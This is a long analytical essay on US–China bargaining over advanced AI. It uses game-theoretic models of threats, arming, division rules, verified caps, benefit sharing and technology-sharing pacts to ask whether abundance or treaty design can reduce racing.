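The evidence on the gap between American and Chinese AI is mixed. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. According to the passage Wilkins quotes in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025.

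The percentage comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between their answers. VietNamNet's *Trung Quốc gần như ‘xóa sổ’ lợi thế AI của Mỹ* gives the underlying scores, in which the American lead fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026. A 300-point lead means that users prefer the higher-scoring model about 85% of the time, and a 39-point lead about 56% of the time. The change is large, but users' preferences in ordinary conversation may be weak evidence of military or research capability.

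The US lead over China looks wider when it is estimated in months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, September 2026) puts the usual Western estimate at around six months and describes chips as America's one undeniable advantage. The United States also had $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, over 20 times China's disclosed figure, though Business Today notes that this comparison probably understates Chinese state funding.

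More recent reports disagree about the trend. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by Chinese state media in October, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Stanford had reported a smaller gap of 2.7% in March, so the two figures probably come from different measures. In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

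Such a crackdown could matter a lot if Gan is right about how much a follower relies on diffusion. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing its own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. But nobody has shown how many months of extra lead would raise the American no-deal payoff by about 60%, the increase needed to make a year's wait worthwhile in the two-date example. The evidence is too weak to support waiting for better terms.

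It is unclear from official statements whether Washington is delaying an agreement in order to negotiate from strength. VOA reports that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. That could be part of such a strategy, but he could also want the lead for its own sake. Dulles was much more explicit in his memo, which he did not write for the public.

American officials emphasise the size of their lead, while Chinese state media emphasise how fast it is shrinking. If each government believes its own side's account, both may expect better terms next year. The shares they expect could then easily add up to more than a deal today can provide.

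## Whether much larger gains make threats less worthwhile

Most of the examples so far divide 100 units, but advanced AI could make an agreement worth far more. An extra 5 units hardly seems worth fighting over in a deal worth 10,000, so a large increase in wealth might discourage threats more than any treaty. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has argued along these lines since at least 2018.

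### Drexler's argument from abundance

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) starts with two parties that each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses. He then lets the stock grow, first by 50% and then a thousandfold. He assumes logarithmic utility, so each doubling of a party's resources adds the same amount of utility.

Suppose two parties each hold half of a stock of 1 unit. If the stock grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the total, its rival is left with 0.15 units, much less than the 0.5 it had before. If the stock instead grows a thousandfold, the same division leaves the rival with 100 units, 200 times what it had, so even a very unequal division would make both sides far richer. Drexler calls the range of outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

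Drexler also argues that "greed brings risk", because a party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance. He gives no figures, but his assumptions imply some. Taking 90% of the total instead of 50% adds 0.59 to a party's utility, however large the total is. Over what the party has today, an equal share of the 50% expansion adds 0.41, while an equal share of the thousandfold expansion adds 6.91. If a failed grab leaves the party with only what it has today, the grab is worth trying after the smaller expansion when the chance of failure is below 59%, but after the larger one only when it is below 8%.

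The risk of failure accounts for most of the difference here, since the reward for greed is 0.59 in both cases. Drexler acknowledges the difficulty in a 2024 essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Under logarithmic utility, doubling an income from $100,000 to $200,000 counts the same as doubling it from $100 million to $200 million, although most people would care much more about the first. He therefore judges the outcomes from a party's present position, where the difference between two enormous fortunes seems small.

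The argument in the essay also depends on decision-makers facing the whole expansion as a single choice. A thousandfold expansion is about 17 successive expansions of 50%, and if states bargained over each separately, the stronger temptation would return every time. At 3.5% a year, roughly the historical rate of world growth, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. The argument works only if AI brings that within a government's planning horizon and governments believe in advance that it will. In 2018 Drexler thought such prospects were too far outside ordinary policy debate for governments to take seriously. By November 2026 the American president was talking openly about superintelligence, but as a race that somebody would win.

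Drexler compares sharing with grabbing, but a state preparing for talks faces a narrower choice of whether to spend resources on a threat or a better fallback to improve its terms. The right choice depends on how the no-deal payoffs change as the total grows.

### If threats affect only a fixed amount

Suppose the deal grows from 100 units to 10,000 while the no-deal payoffs stay at 20 and 10. The leader gets half the total plus 5, so its payoff rises from 55 to 5,005. Its premium over an even split is still 5 units, but its share falls from 55% to 50.05%.

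Spending on threat capacity doesn't grow either. In the earlier model of two equal sides, each spends a quarter of what would survive a conflict. If they could fight over only 100 units, and conflict would destroy a fifth of those, each side would spend 20 units no matter how large the deal became. If the total grew from 100 units to 10,000, their combined spending would fall from 40% of the total to 0.4%.

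When the gains are much larger, a threat still earns the same number of units, but it puts more at risk. Suppose the leader can threaten to halve the follower's no-deal payoff from 10 to 5, which would bring the leader 2.5 more units but might make the talks fail. With 100 units to divide, the threat is worthwhile if it raises the chance of failure by less than 6.7 percentage points. With 10,000 units, it must raise that chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, or about one in 2,000. This is Drexler's point about greed and risk in bargaining terms, and it is very strong here.

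### If the no-deal payoffs grow with the total

AI might also raise what each side could get without a deal. If both no-deal payoffs grow a hundredfold, to 2,000 and 1,000, the leader gets 5,500. Its share is again 55%, and its premium is now 500 units.

Multiplying every figure by 100 has the same effect as measuring in smaller units, so it can't change anyone's incentives. In the model of two equal sides fighting over everything, each side spends 2,000 on threat capacity instead of 20. Halving the follower's no-deal payoff brings the leader 250 units, and the leader will still accept up to a 6.7% risk of failure to get them.

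The condition that separates these results comes from the half-the-difference formula. Dividing the leader's payoff by the total gives its share:

½ + (d₁ − d₂)/(2S).

The share approaches one half only if the difference between the no-deal payoffs grows more slowly than the total. How fast the payoffs themselves grow doesn't matter. For example, the leader gets 5,005 when the no-deal payoffs are 2,010 and 2,000, just as it did when they were 20 and 10.

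An even split doesn't guarantee low spending, though, since two equally strong sides might each spend 2,000 to stay equal. Their spending stays fixed only if the amount they could fight over stays fixed. In reality, that amount may grow, but by less than the total. If the two sides could fight over the original 100 units and a tenth of everything added since, the contested amount would be 1,090 and each would spend 218, almost eleven times as much as before. But their combined spending would be 4.4% of the total.

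### If each extra unit matters less

Drexler's logarithmic utility gives a mixed result. If the no-deal payoffs stay at 20 and 10, Nash's rule maximises

ln(x/20) × ln((S − x)/10),

where x is what the leader gets. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(S − x) × ln((S − x)/10) = x × ln(x/20).

The leader gets 57.7 out of 100, and 5,252 out of 10,000. Its share falls to 52.5%, but its premium rises from 7.7 units to 252. The premium is approximately

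(S/2) × ln(d₁/d₂) / (ln(S/2d₁) + ln(S/2d₂) + 2).

The first logarithm depends only on the ratio of the no-deal payoffs, which stays at two to one. The denominator grows with the total, so the leader's premium shrinks as a fraction of the deal. But the denominator grows so slowly that the premium still increases in units. Even with a million units to divide, the leader would get 51.5%.

| As the total grows from 100 to 10,000 | Leader's share | Leader's premium in units | Highest added risk of failure worth taking to halve the follower's no-deal payoff |
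|---|---|---|---|
| No-deal payoffs stay at 20 and 10 | 55% → 50.05% | 5 → 5 | 6.7% → 0.05% |
| No-deal payoffs grow with the total | 55% → 55% | 5 → 500 | 6.7% → 6.7% |
| No-deal payoffs stay at 20 and 10, logarithmic utility | 57.7% → 52.5% | 7.7 → 252 | 8.1% → 0.8% |

With diminishing returns, a modest increase in one side's no-deal payoff can bring it a much larger increase in the deal. Suppose there are 10,000 units to divide and the follower would have only 10 without a deal. A leader that raises its own no-deal payoff from 20 to 40 gets about 280 more units in the deal, compared with 10 more if there were no diminishing returns. Diminishing returns make the leader value extra units less, but they also make the follower value its first few hundred units very highly, so it will concede a lot to avoid losing them.

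The effect is strongest when a party faces ruin. If the follower's no-deal payoff were 0.01, the leader would get 68% of the 10,000 units, and the leader's share approaches 100% as that payoff approaches zero. Drexler's utility function therefore supports his argument about ordinary greed, but not about threats to a rival's survival.

The timing of a party's spending on threats also matters. Measured in utility, the leader's premium is worth about a third as much in the larger deal as in the smaller one. A leader that paid from today's income, with the same logarithmic utility for that income, would give up 13% of it for the premium when the deal is worth 100, but only 5% when the deal is worth 10,000. States build their threat capacity before the talks, from present budgets, so this supports Drexler's argument.

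### When trade makes arming unattractive

Drexler treats wealth as something that arrives and then needs dividing. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (2018), the extra wealth exists only if the two sides stay at peace, and this changes their reasons to arm.

Two countries each start with R units of a resource such as land or oil. Each turns some of it into arms, and both have a claim on everything that remains. If they go to war, each country's chance of winning is its share of all the arms, and the winner takes the whole remainder but has nobody to trade with. If they settle, they divide the remainder by an agreed rule, and each makes a different good. They then trade, because producing consumption goods takes fewer resources with both countries' goods than with one alone. The less one country's good can replace the other's, the more they gain from trade.

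If trade more than doubles what the countries could produce separately, a country does better with half of the resource and a trading partner than with the whole resource and no partner. If the gains are smaller, it does better with the whole resource.

When R is 100, countries that expect war each convert 50 units into arms. The figures below are for countries that settle by Nash's rule, and they follow from the paper's equations.

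| Trade multiplies output by | Arms per country under Nash's rule | Final output per country | Final output if neither armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 36.7 | 90 | 141 |
| 2 | 20 | 160 | 200 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 383 | 400 |

The threat of war affects only the resource, not the gains from trade, much as when no-deal payoffs stay at 20 and 10. But here spending on arms falls as the gains from trade rise, instead of staying level, because each unit of arms uses up resources that have become more valuable in trade.

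Under Nash's rule, arming never falls to zero, however large the gains from trade. Suppose trade multiplies output by four and neither country is armed. If one country then acquires a single weapon, it would be certain to win a war. Nash's rule therefore gives it about 57% of the resource, and its output rises by 4%. The other country has the same incentive, so both arm a little.

Other rules can remove the incentive to buy weapons. Under the equal-sacrifice rule, each country gives up the same amount compared with the best outcome it could hope for. If trade at least doubles output, that best outcome doesn't depend on war. For example, if trade exactly doubles output, a country free to choose would take 85% of the resource and leave its rival 15%, because it wants the rival's goods. Weapons don't change either country's best outcome, so they don't change the division, and neither country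 buys any.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos also examine a rule that gives both countries equal gains over war. This rule matched Nash's in the earlier examples because the parties could transfer value one for one. Here the rules differ, because handing over some of the resource changes how much the two countries produce together. The equal-gains rule allows peace without arms if trade multiplies output by between two and four, although the countries could also end up in an arms race. Unarmed peace breaks down if trade multiplies output by more than four, because a country that armed alone would get most of the resource and the rule would still leave its rival enough to be a useful trading partner.

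Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that when Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos earlier ranked division rules, they left out trade and found no rule of this kind that ended arming altogether. How the rules compare is a separate question from how much abundance helps, but the two interact in the model.

Neither country would choose war in this one-period model, whichever rule they use. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that this may not hold if the countries meet again and can't commit to future divisions, because winning a war could then end the need to arm, as in Skaperdas's model of continuing rivalry. They also say the historical evidence on whether trade promotes peace is mixed.

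For AI, the more serious doubt is whether the leader would need the follower at all. The United States is already paying to replace Chinese rare earths, and China is paying to replace American chips. In the model, this reduces the gains from trade and gives each country more reason to arm. An AI system that could design and make almost anything at home could make each country much richer while reducing its need to trade with its rival even further.

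### Rank, security and control

Even a hundredfold increase in wealth wouldn't let more people rank first. Drexler suggests that people could keep their relative positions while everyone became much richer. In his example, the world's poorest have orbital spacecraft, while billionaires stay on top and build starships. This would satisfy people who care about both comfort and rank. But Drexler admits in his 2024 essay that a desire for power over others "remains problematic".

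Abundance might even increase competition for rank. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect people to spend more on status once machines have met most of their other needs. For example, people might pay extra for live theatre or handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them.

Catalini and colleagues also propose a simple formula for rivalry between states. A state's security utility is

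its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability,

where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's strength. They conclude that rivalry locks states into a race at the expense of safety. The formula doesn't quite establish this, because it counts every gain in a state's own capability as a benefit and includes no cost for an accident. A state would therefore race even if ψ were zero. What a positive ψ adds is a reason to hold the rival back.

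Catalini and colleagues don't work out what the formula implies for bargaining. Suppose the leader and follower are dividing 100 units of capability, with no-deal payoffs of 20 and 10, and ψ is one half for both. They still agree on 55–45, because ψ is the same for both. But the leader's gain from signing drops from 35 to 17.5, since half of what the follower gains now counts as a loss to the leader. Threatening to halve the follower's no-deal payoff would move 2.5 units from the follower to the leader, which the leader values at 3.75. To make that threat, it would accept up to a 20% chance that the talks fail, compared with 6.7% if it cared only about its own share. If ψ is 0.9, the leader would rather let the talks fail and carry out the threat than sign the 55–45 deal.

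If ψ is 1, the two sides have nothing to bargain over. The leader is 10 units ahead with or without a deal, even when the total is 10,000 and the deal is 5,005 to 4,995. If ψ is below 1, larger gains still make threats less worthwhile, provided the no-deal payoffs stay fixed. With ψ at one half and 10,000 units to divide, the leader would accept only a 0.15% risk. Nobody has estimated ψ for the United States or China, and it probably differs between kinds of capability, since a government may care a great deal if a rival gets better missiles but hardly at all if it gets better medicines.

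Control is even harder to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a decisive advantage in superintelligence could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy headed by one state. If a race decides which state that is, the loser will have no way to enforce a promise of abundance. Its share of the new wealth will depend on the winner's goodwill, so the promise is worth little to it.

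Larger gains can then make racing more attractive. In Tan's model, with the numbers used earlier, raising the value of a safe system from 40 to 4,000 increases the advantage of going first from 21 units to 2,793. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) sets the value of victory at 1 and measures the harm from losing control of AI on the same scale, where it can exceed 1. If victory became a hundred times more valuable and the harm stayed the same, the harm would be only a hundredth as large on that scale, and a moratorium would be harder to justify out of self-interest.

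### Whether AI adds to destruction as fast as to production

Threats would matter less if AI increased output a hundredfold without making states better able to hurt each other. But AI is more likely to increase both output and states' ability to hurt each other. How this affects bargaining depends on who would suffer from the damage.

As in the earlier spending model, sides spend less on threats when conflict would ruin the prize for everyone. Two equal sides dividing 10,000 units would each still spend only 20 on threat capacity if a conflict would destroy 99.2% of the total. One-sided damage encourages spending. If the leader can impose a loss of 1,000 on the follower without suffering any itself, the leader's share of the deal rises by 500. If the follower can do the same to the leader, the two threats cancel out, but each side still has a strong reason to spend on weapons or defences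 that would give it an advantage.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes investing in defence. He accepts that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage but argues that it could also make defence more stable. He thinks defenders who prepare unopposed could become strong enough to contain even hostile AI systems. His argument is about AI systems with dangerous goals, not governments. A rival government would notice the preparations and might well oppose them, because a state with very good defences can attack others more safely.

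In the 2018 talk, Drexler describes this security dilemma and suggests that purely defensive systems could be a way out. A commenter in the online discussion *gradual paths to collective flourishing* paraphrases a related point of his, that each kind of attack has some ratio between the cost of attacking and the cost of defending. Defences have usually been hard to tell apart from offensive weapons, but better verification could let a state prove that it is building only defences. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later summary of his essays, also lists verification and abundance as reasons for states to cooperate.

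Wealth could help defenders. If stopping an attack costs five times as much as launching it, a state would have to spend about 5% of its income on defence to stop an equally rich rival that spends 1% on attack. A very rich state could afford that without hardship. Growth alone doesn't lower that share, however, because the attacker gets richer too.

The shortage of Chinese magnets in 2025 suggests that the harm a state can threaten can grow with production. When the shortage stopped a Ford plant, the damage depended on the value of the cars, not the price of the magnets. If AI makes factories more productive but leaves them dependent on a few suppliers of chips, minerals or computing power, cutting off those supplies will do correspondingly more harm. States can reduce this exposure by finding substitutes, but substitutes are costly and reduce the trade that makes peace attractive.

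For two rival states, this evidence fits no-deal payoffs that grow with the total better than payoffs that stay fixed. The AI systems that increase output would also strengthen a state's position in a dispute, and neither government acts as if its rival could threaten only today's wealth. No-deal payoffs may well grow less than proportionally, since some benefits are hard to seize or withhold. For example, once a laboratory has published the formula for a new drug, no state can take the knowledge back. Logarithmic utility probably describes how a household values income better than how a government values security, because being slightly behind a rival could matter a great deal.

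The fraction of the new wealth that each side could threaten is unknown, and it greatly affects how much each would spend. If it is a tenth, as in the example, each side spends 218. If it is nearly all, each would spend close to 2,000. Drexler's proposals for defence and verification would lower that fraction, and without them his argument from abundance is much weaker.

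## Settlement rules that remove the reward for threats

The reward for a threat depends on the rule for dividing the gains as well as on the damage a party can do. Under the half-the-difference formula, the leader gets half a unit for each unit it adds to the difference between the two no-deal payoffs. The parties could instead agree to give that difference less weight. If the weight is w, the leader gets

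S/2 + w × (d₁ − d₂)

and the follower gets the rest. Nash's rule is the case where w is one half. With no-deal payoffs of 20 and 10, a weight of one quarter gives 52.5–47.5, and a weight of zero gives 50–50.

In the earlier model of two equal sides, where conflict destroys a fraction k of the total, each side spends (1 − k)S/4 on threat capacity under Nash's rule. The reward for each unit of spending is proportional to w, and so is the amount that each side spends, which becomes

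g = w(1 − k)S/2.

| Weight on the difference (S = 100, k = 0.2) | Each side spends | Each side gets in the deal | Each side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Nash) | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 1/4 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Equal sides get 50 each whatever the weight, so a lower weight costs neither of them anything and saves both the expense of arming.

### When a party would rather walk away

A rule cannot ignore no-deal payoffs completely. Suppose a deal is worth 100 units, and without one the leader could get 70 and the follower 10. An equal split offers the leader 50, so it walks away, although a deal would create 20 more units than they could get separately. Nash's rule splits those 20 units equally, which gives the leader 80. The weight on the 60-unit difference between their no-deal payoffs has to be at least one third to raise the leader's share from 50 to 70.

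The parties could adopt the deal-me-out rule and split equally unless one of them could get more than 50 without a deal. But, as with outside options, a party that can almost do without an agreement would then gain the most from racing.

The same problem makes the result in the last row of the table fragile. If neither side has spent anything, a side that buys one unit of threat capacity is certain to win a conflict worth 80, so it will refuse 50. Neither side gains by fighting if both keep enough capacity. Against a rival with 5 units, a side that plans to fight does best to spend 15. It can expect to win 60 and keep 45 after that spending, the same as if it had spent 5 and accepted an equal split. In this example, a weight below one eighth would bring spending below 5 and give one side a reason to arm and refuse the settlement. If conflict would destroy half the total or more, neither side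 could get more than 50 by fighting, and an equal split could hold without any arms.

However, the side that spent 15 might refuse the agreed rule and, instead of fighting, bargain by Nash's rule, which would give it 70, or 55 after subtracting what it spent. If either side can always do this, every weight below one half fails and both go back to spending 20. The agreed rule therefore has to bind both sides after they have armed, when the stronger side has the most reason to reject it.

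### Three rules compared

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines which division rule leads to the least arming. In its model, two parties claim the same piece of land. Each has a fixed amount of labour, which it can use to make guns or to work the land, and each may also own some land that nobody disputes. If they fight, their guns determine the odds and the winner takes all the contested land. If they settle, they divide it by a rule that both know before they arm. Each extra unit of land adds less output than the one before, so both would rather have a guaranteed share than gamble on winning everything.

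The rules use two reference points for each party. One is its no-deal payoff, the output it expects from a fight. The other is its "ideal" payoff, the output it would have if its rival got only the minimum the rival would accept.

Split-the-surplus gives the parties equal gains over their no-deal payoffs, and equal sacrifice makes them give up equal amounts from their ideal payoffs. Garfinkel and Syropoulos later applied both rules to trade. The third rule, Kalai–Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the distance from its no-deal payoff to its ideal payoff.

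For two identical parties, Anbarci and colleagues prove that arming is highest under split-the-surplus and lowest under equal sacrifice, with Kalai–Smorodinsky in between. Each party gets half the land under all three rules, so both are best off under equal sacrifice, where they arm least. The figures below apply their definitions to a simple case. Each party has 100 units of labour, the two contest 100 units of land and own no other land, and output is the square root of the product of land and labour.

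| How they settle the claim | Labour each spends on guns | Output of each |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 35.4 (expected) |
| Split-the-surplus | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35.0 | 57.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | 26.8 | 60.5 |
| Equal split, no guns | 0 | 70.7 |

Anbarci and colleagues left out Nash's rule because it is hard to compare with the others algebraically, but it resembled the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in their simulations. Each party in this example spends 35.4 under Nash's rule.

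Equal sacrifice discourages arming because guns affect the division only indirectly. At equal strength, each party would accept a quarter of the land to avoid a fight, so the most either can hope for is three quarters. Under split-the-surplus, a new gun affects the division by changing the no-deal payoffs, where a party has little land and values more of it highly. Under equal sacrifice, the gun lowers the rival's minimum and so raises its owner's ideal share above three quarters, where extra land adds about 1.7 times less output in this example. The gun's cost also reduces its owner's own ideal payoff under equal sacrifice, whereas under split-the-surplus it reduces the surplus that both parties share.

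The ranking therefore holds only when returns diminish. If the leader and follower can transfer value one for one, with no-deal payoffs of 20 and 10, their ideal payoffs are 90 and 80. Equal sacrifice takes 35 from each and gives a 55–45 split, as the other rules do. A unit of threat capacity is also worth the same under all three. Choosing equal sacrifice over Nash's rule might therefore achieve little for income from AI. The choice could matter more for security or control, where the first units are probably worth more than the last.

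The ranking can also fail when the parties are very unequal, or when the contested land matters little compared with what they already own. The choice of rule then affects who gets the larger share as well as how much both spend, and the stronger party may lose more from a less favourable division than it saves on guns. Anbarci and colleagues could not resolve the unequal case algebraically. In their numerical work, equal sacrifice remained best for both parties unless the inequality was substantial, and neither of the other two rules was ever best for both.

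The weighted rule shows how a strong party can lose by disarming. Suppose S is 100, k is 0.2 and each unit the leader spends on arms counts for three of the follower's. Under Nash's rule, each side spends 15 and the deal is 70–30, so the leader keeps 55 and the follower 15. The leader would reject an equal split without arms, because 50 is less than 55. It would do so whenever its advantage was more than about 2.4 to one. But both sides would do better with a fixed 60–40 division and no arms than under Nash's rule.

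Anbarci and colleagues think their result may explain why diplomats condemn threats while their governments go on arming. A shared norm against threats could reduce the weight threats carry, and so the money states spend on them. But the paper takes the division rule as given and does not explain why a well-armed state would respect the norm.

### Fixing the baseline at a past date

The parties can base the division on their no-deal payoffs at a date that has already passed. If those payoffs were 20 and 10, the division is 55–45 whatever the parties build afterwards. A leader whose no-deal payoff later rises to 40 still gets 55, not 65, so it has no bargaining reason to raise that payoff.

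A rule that fixes shares by the parties' strength on a single date stops working if they know the date in advance. Suppose two equal sides will divide 100 units a year for ten years, and ignore discounting. If they bargain every year and threat capacity lasts only a year, each spends 20 units a year, or 200 in all. If they instead announce that their strength on one future date will fix the shares for the whole decade, each unit of capacity on that date affects the division of 1,000 units. Each side then spends the same 200 units, but all of it before the date. A short notice period would limit how much capacity they could build, though they might waste more in the rush.

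A date in the past avoids this once, but governments may then expect the next agreement to use a recent date too, and start racing to be ready for it. The leader will also refuse the old terms if its no-deal payoff rises above 55. The parties would have to agree on what each could have got on the chosen date without a deal. A substitute such as the number of AI chips each state had installed would be easier to measure, but would favour whichever side had bought chips early.

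### Verified caps on capability

The parties can also limit threat capacity itself rather than change the reward for it. Two equal sides that each spend the permitted 5 keep 45, but either could cheat by spending 15 and keep 55. If inspectors check both sides before the talks, any excess they find has to be dismantled. When they have a 50% chance of finding it, cheating with 15 is no longer better than complying. Cheating with 9 would still leave a side with 46.7 on average, so small violations remain worthwhile. To deter all violations, the inspectors need a 75% chance of finding the excess.

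Tighter caps need better inspection, because a small hidden programme greatly changes the odds of winning when both sides have very little. With a cap of 10, a 50% chance of detection is enough, but a cap of 1 requires 95%.

Inspection between rivals has worked before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. The paper also argues that a country that pauses alone can lose years of work without making the world safer, which is a reason to make caps mutual. But missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities, and in Gan's model, growing computing power makes a pause steadily more expensive to monitor. A cap also means losing whatever useful products the extra capability would have made.

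A cap that preserves the leader's advantage may be hardest on the follower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that inspectors should expect the follower to be tempted to break the cap first, and that visible compliance by one side could help keep the other compliant, though governments may be more disciplined than people in an experiment.

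### Shares that fall when a party races

A treaty could let the parties build as much threat capacity as they like but charge them for it. Suppose they divide the gains by Nash's rule, and each side then pays its rival t units for every unit it has spent on threat capacity. The private cost of a unit rises from 1 to 1 + t, and each side spends 20/(1 + t). If t is 1, each side spends 10 instead of 20. The payments cancel out because both sides spend the same amount, so each keeps 40.

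Raising the charge reduces spending further until the charge reaches 3, where each side spends 5 and keeps 45. Above 3, a side does better by arming heavily, refusing to pay and fighting. A low weight on the difference has the same limit, since in both cases a party can escape the rule by leaving.

The charge also requires someone to decide what counts as racing. A new data centre might train a cyber weapon or run a health service, and its owner will say it is for the health service. The rival receives the payment, so it has a reason to call any new data centre a weapons project. A charge on something easy to count, such as chips, would reduce these disputes, but it would also tax useful investment.

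### Benefits in return for restraint

The leader can also pay the follower not to race. Suppose the follower could spend 4 units to raise its no-deal payoff by 10. It would get 5 more units in the deal, a net gain of 1, and the leader would lose 5. If the leader instead pays the follower 3 units not to race, each side is 2 units better off than if the follower had raced.

Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers what the United States could offer other states, including money, monitored access to advanced models, defensive technology such as protection against biological weapons, and a role in decisions about AI development. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which changes the relative strength of the two sides. Justen thinks China might demand power in exchange for stopping its most advanced work, because otherwise it would have to trust the United States to keep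 the agreement once the United States had sole control of a powerful technology.

Such offers can cause the race they are meant to prevent. In the example, the leader pays only because the follower can race. A follower without that ability would get nothing, so it would be willing to spend up to 3 units to acquire it. Justen also warns that states expecting payment for slowing down might speed up first to gain bargaining power. The payment could instead depend on a state's record before anyone proposed the scheme, but that brings back the difficulties of a past baseline.

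The follower also has to believe that the benefits will continue. The leader can cut off access to a model at any time, so it can easily punish cheating, but the follower has little reason to trust a promise of continued access. Justen suggests taking small, reversible steps, so that China would halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it and could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Another suggestion is escrow, in which each state deposits something valuable with a neutral third party and loses it if it is caught breaking the deal. If a state can gain at most 10 by cheating on a cap of 5, and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be worth more than 20.

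These methods may all fail to restrain a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage, since it could afford to lose the deposit and ignore any sanctions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls firm commitments to share benefits "likely technically infeasible" and lists softer ones as a way to build trust. Sharing safety technology is one of the less risky options. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares it with giving the Soviet Union the technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and argues that it would signal a wish to avoid a race. Other states would probably also adopt a working method of controlling AI if someone shared it.

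### Sharing technology so that the follower can still race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses an exchange in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. This exchange does not depend on the leader's good faith. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a system in which most of them have given up nuclear weapons. In the model, two competitors develop technology over time. The benefits go mainly to the developer, while both competitors bear the risks.

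Cash would work less well than shared discoveries as compensation for not racing. A follower that takes regular payments and stops its research falls further behind every year. Eventually it can no longer threaten to race, so the leader stops paying. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment would instead let the follower take the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep it.

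Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Being first to a powerful AI system is worth 100, and the follower has a chance q of getting there first if both race. Accidents in a race would lower each side's payoff by 20. The follower's research would also produce other technology worth 20 to it, so it prefers racing to giving up without compensation, however far behind it is. The follower therefore expects 100q from a race, and the leader expects 100(1 − q) − 20.

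Under the pact, the leader is certain to be first. To stop the gap from growing, it has to share discoveries with the follower. Sharing them is worth 40 to the follower and reduces the leader's advantage by 40, so the leader gets 60 and the follower gets 40.

| Follower's chance of winning a race | Leader: race or pact | Follower: race or pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 or 60 | 10 or 40 | Leader refuses |
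| 30% | 50 or 60 | 30 or 40 | Both accept |
| 50% | 30 or 60 | 50 or 40 | Follower refuses |

The pact works if the follower's chance of winning is between 20% and 40%. Below 20%, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather race than share. It could offer to share less, but then the gap between them would grow and the follower could no longer enforce the deal. Above 40%, the follower would rather try to win. The leader could offer more, but this would bring the follower even closer to overtaking it.

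This result is awkward for the other designs, because a cap or a treaty that dismantled the follower's AI programme would remove a threat that may be the only thing making the leader honour the agreement. A leader too far ahead may have no reason to keep an agreement, which also complicates the usual view that a commanding lead makes one easier.

According to Stafford and Trager, the pact can work without either side monitoring the other perfectly, but only if the discoveries the leader shares can be separated from the technology the follower gives up. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, scholars and policymakers still argue about whether trading peaceful nuclear technology for restraint did more harm than good, and Justen thinks the American "Atoms for Peace" programme may have contributed to proliferation. General-purpose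 AI could be even harder to divide, since the same methods can improve both medical and military models. Nobody knows whether the gap between the United States and China is in the range where such a pact would work.

### Refusing to reward threats

A party can try on its own to make threats unprofitable by refusing to give better terms to anyone who makes them. In the earlier trade example, the leader gets 55 if neither side threatens and 57.5 if only the leader can commit to cutting off trade. If the follower never accepts less than 45, the commitment doesn't improve the leader's deal, and if the talks fail, the leader loses 5 by cutting off trade. A leader that knows this in advance has no reason to make the commitment.

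But the leader may commit before it learns of the follower's policy, or may not believe it. In either case, the two sides' demands exceed the total by 2.5 units and the talks fail, leaving the leader with 15 units and the follower with nothing.

The follower can reduce this danger by refusing only some of the time. If it accepts the demand for 57.5 with 94% probability, the leader expects 0.94 × 57.5 + 0.06 × 15, or about 55, so it gains nothing from the threat. The follower's own expected payoff is about 40. It still loses from the leader's aggression, but much less than if it always refused. The policy works only if the leader can see it beforehand and the follower keeps to it even when accepting would leave the follower better off.

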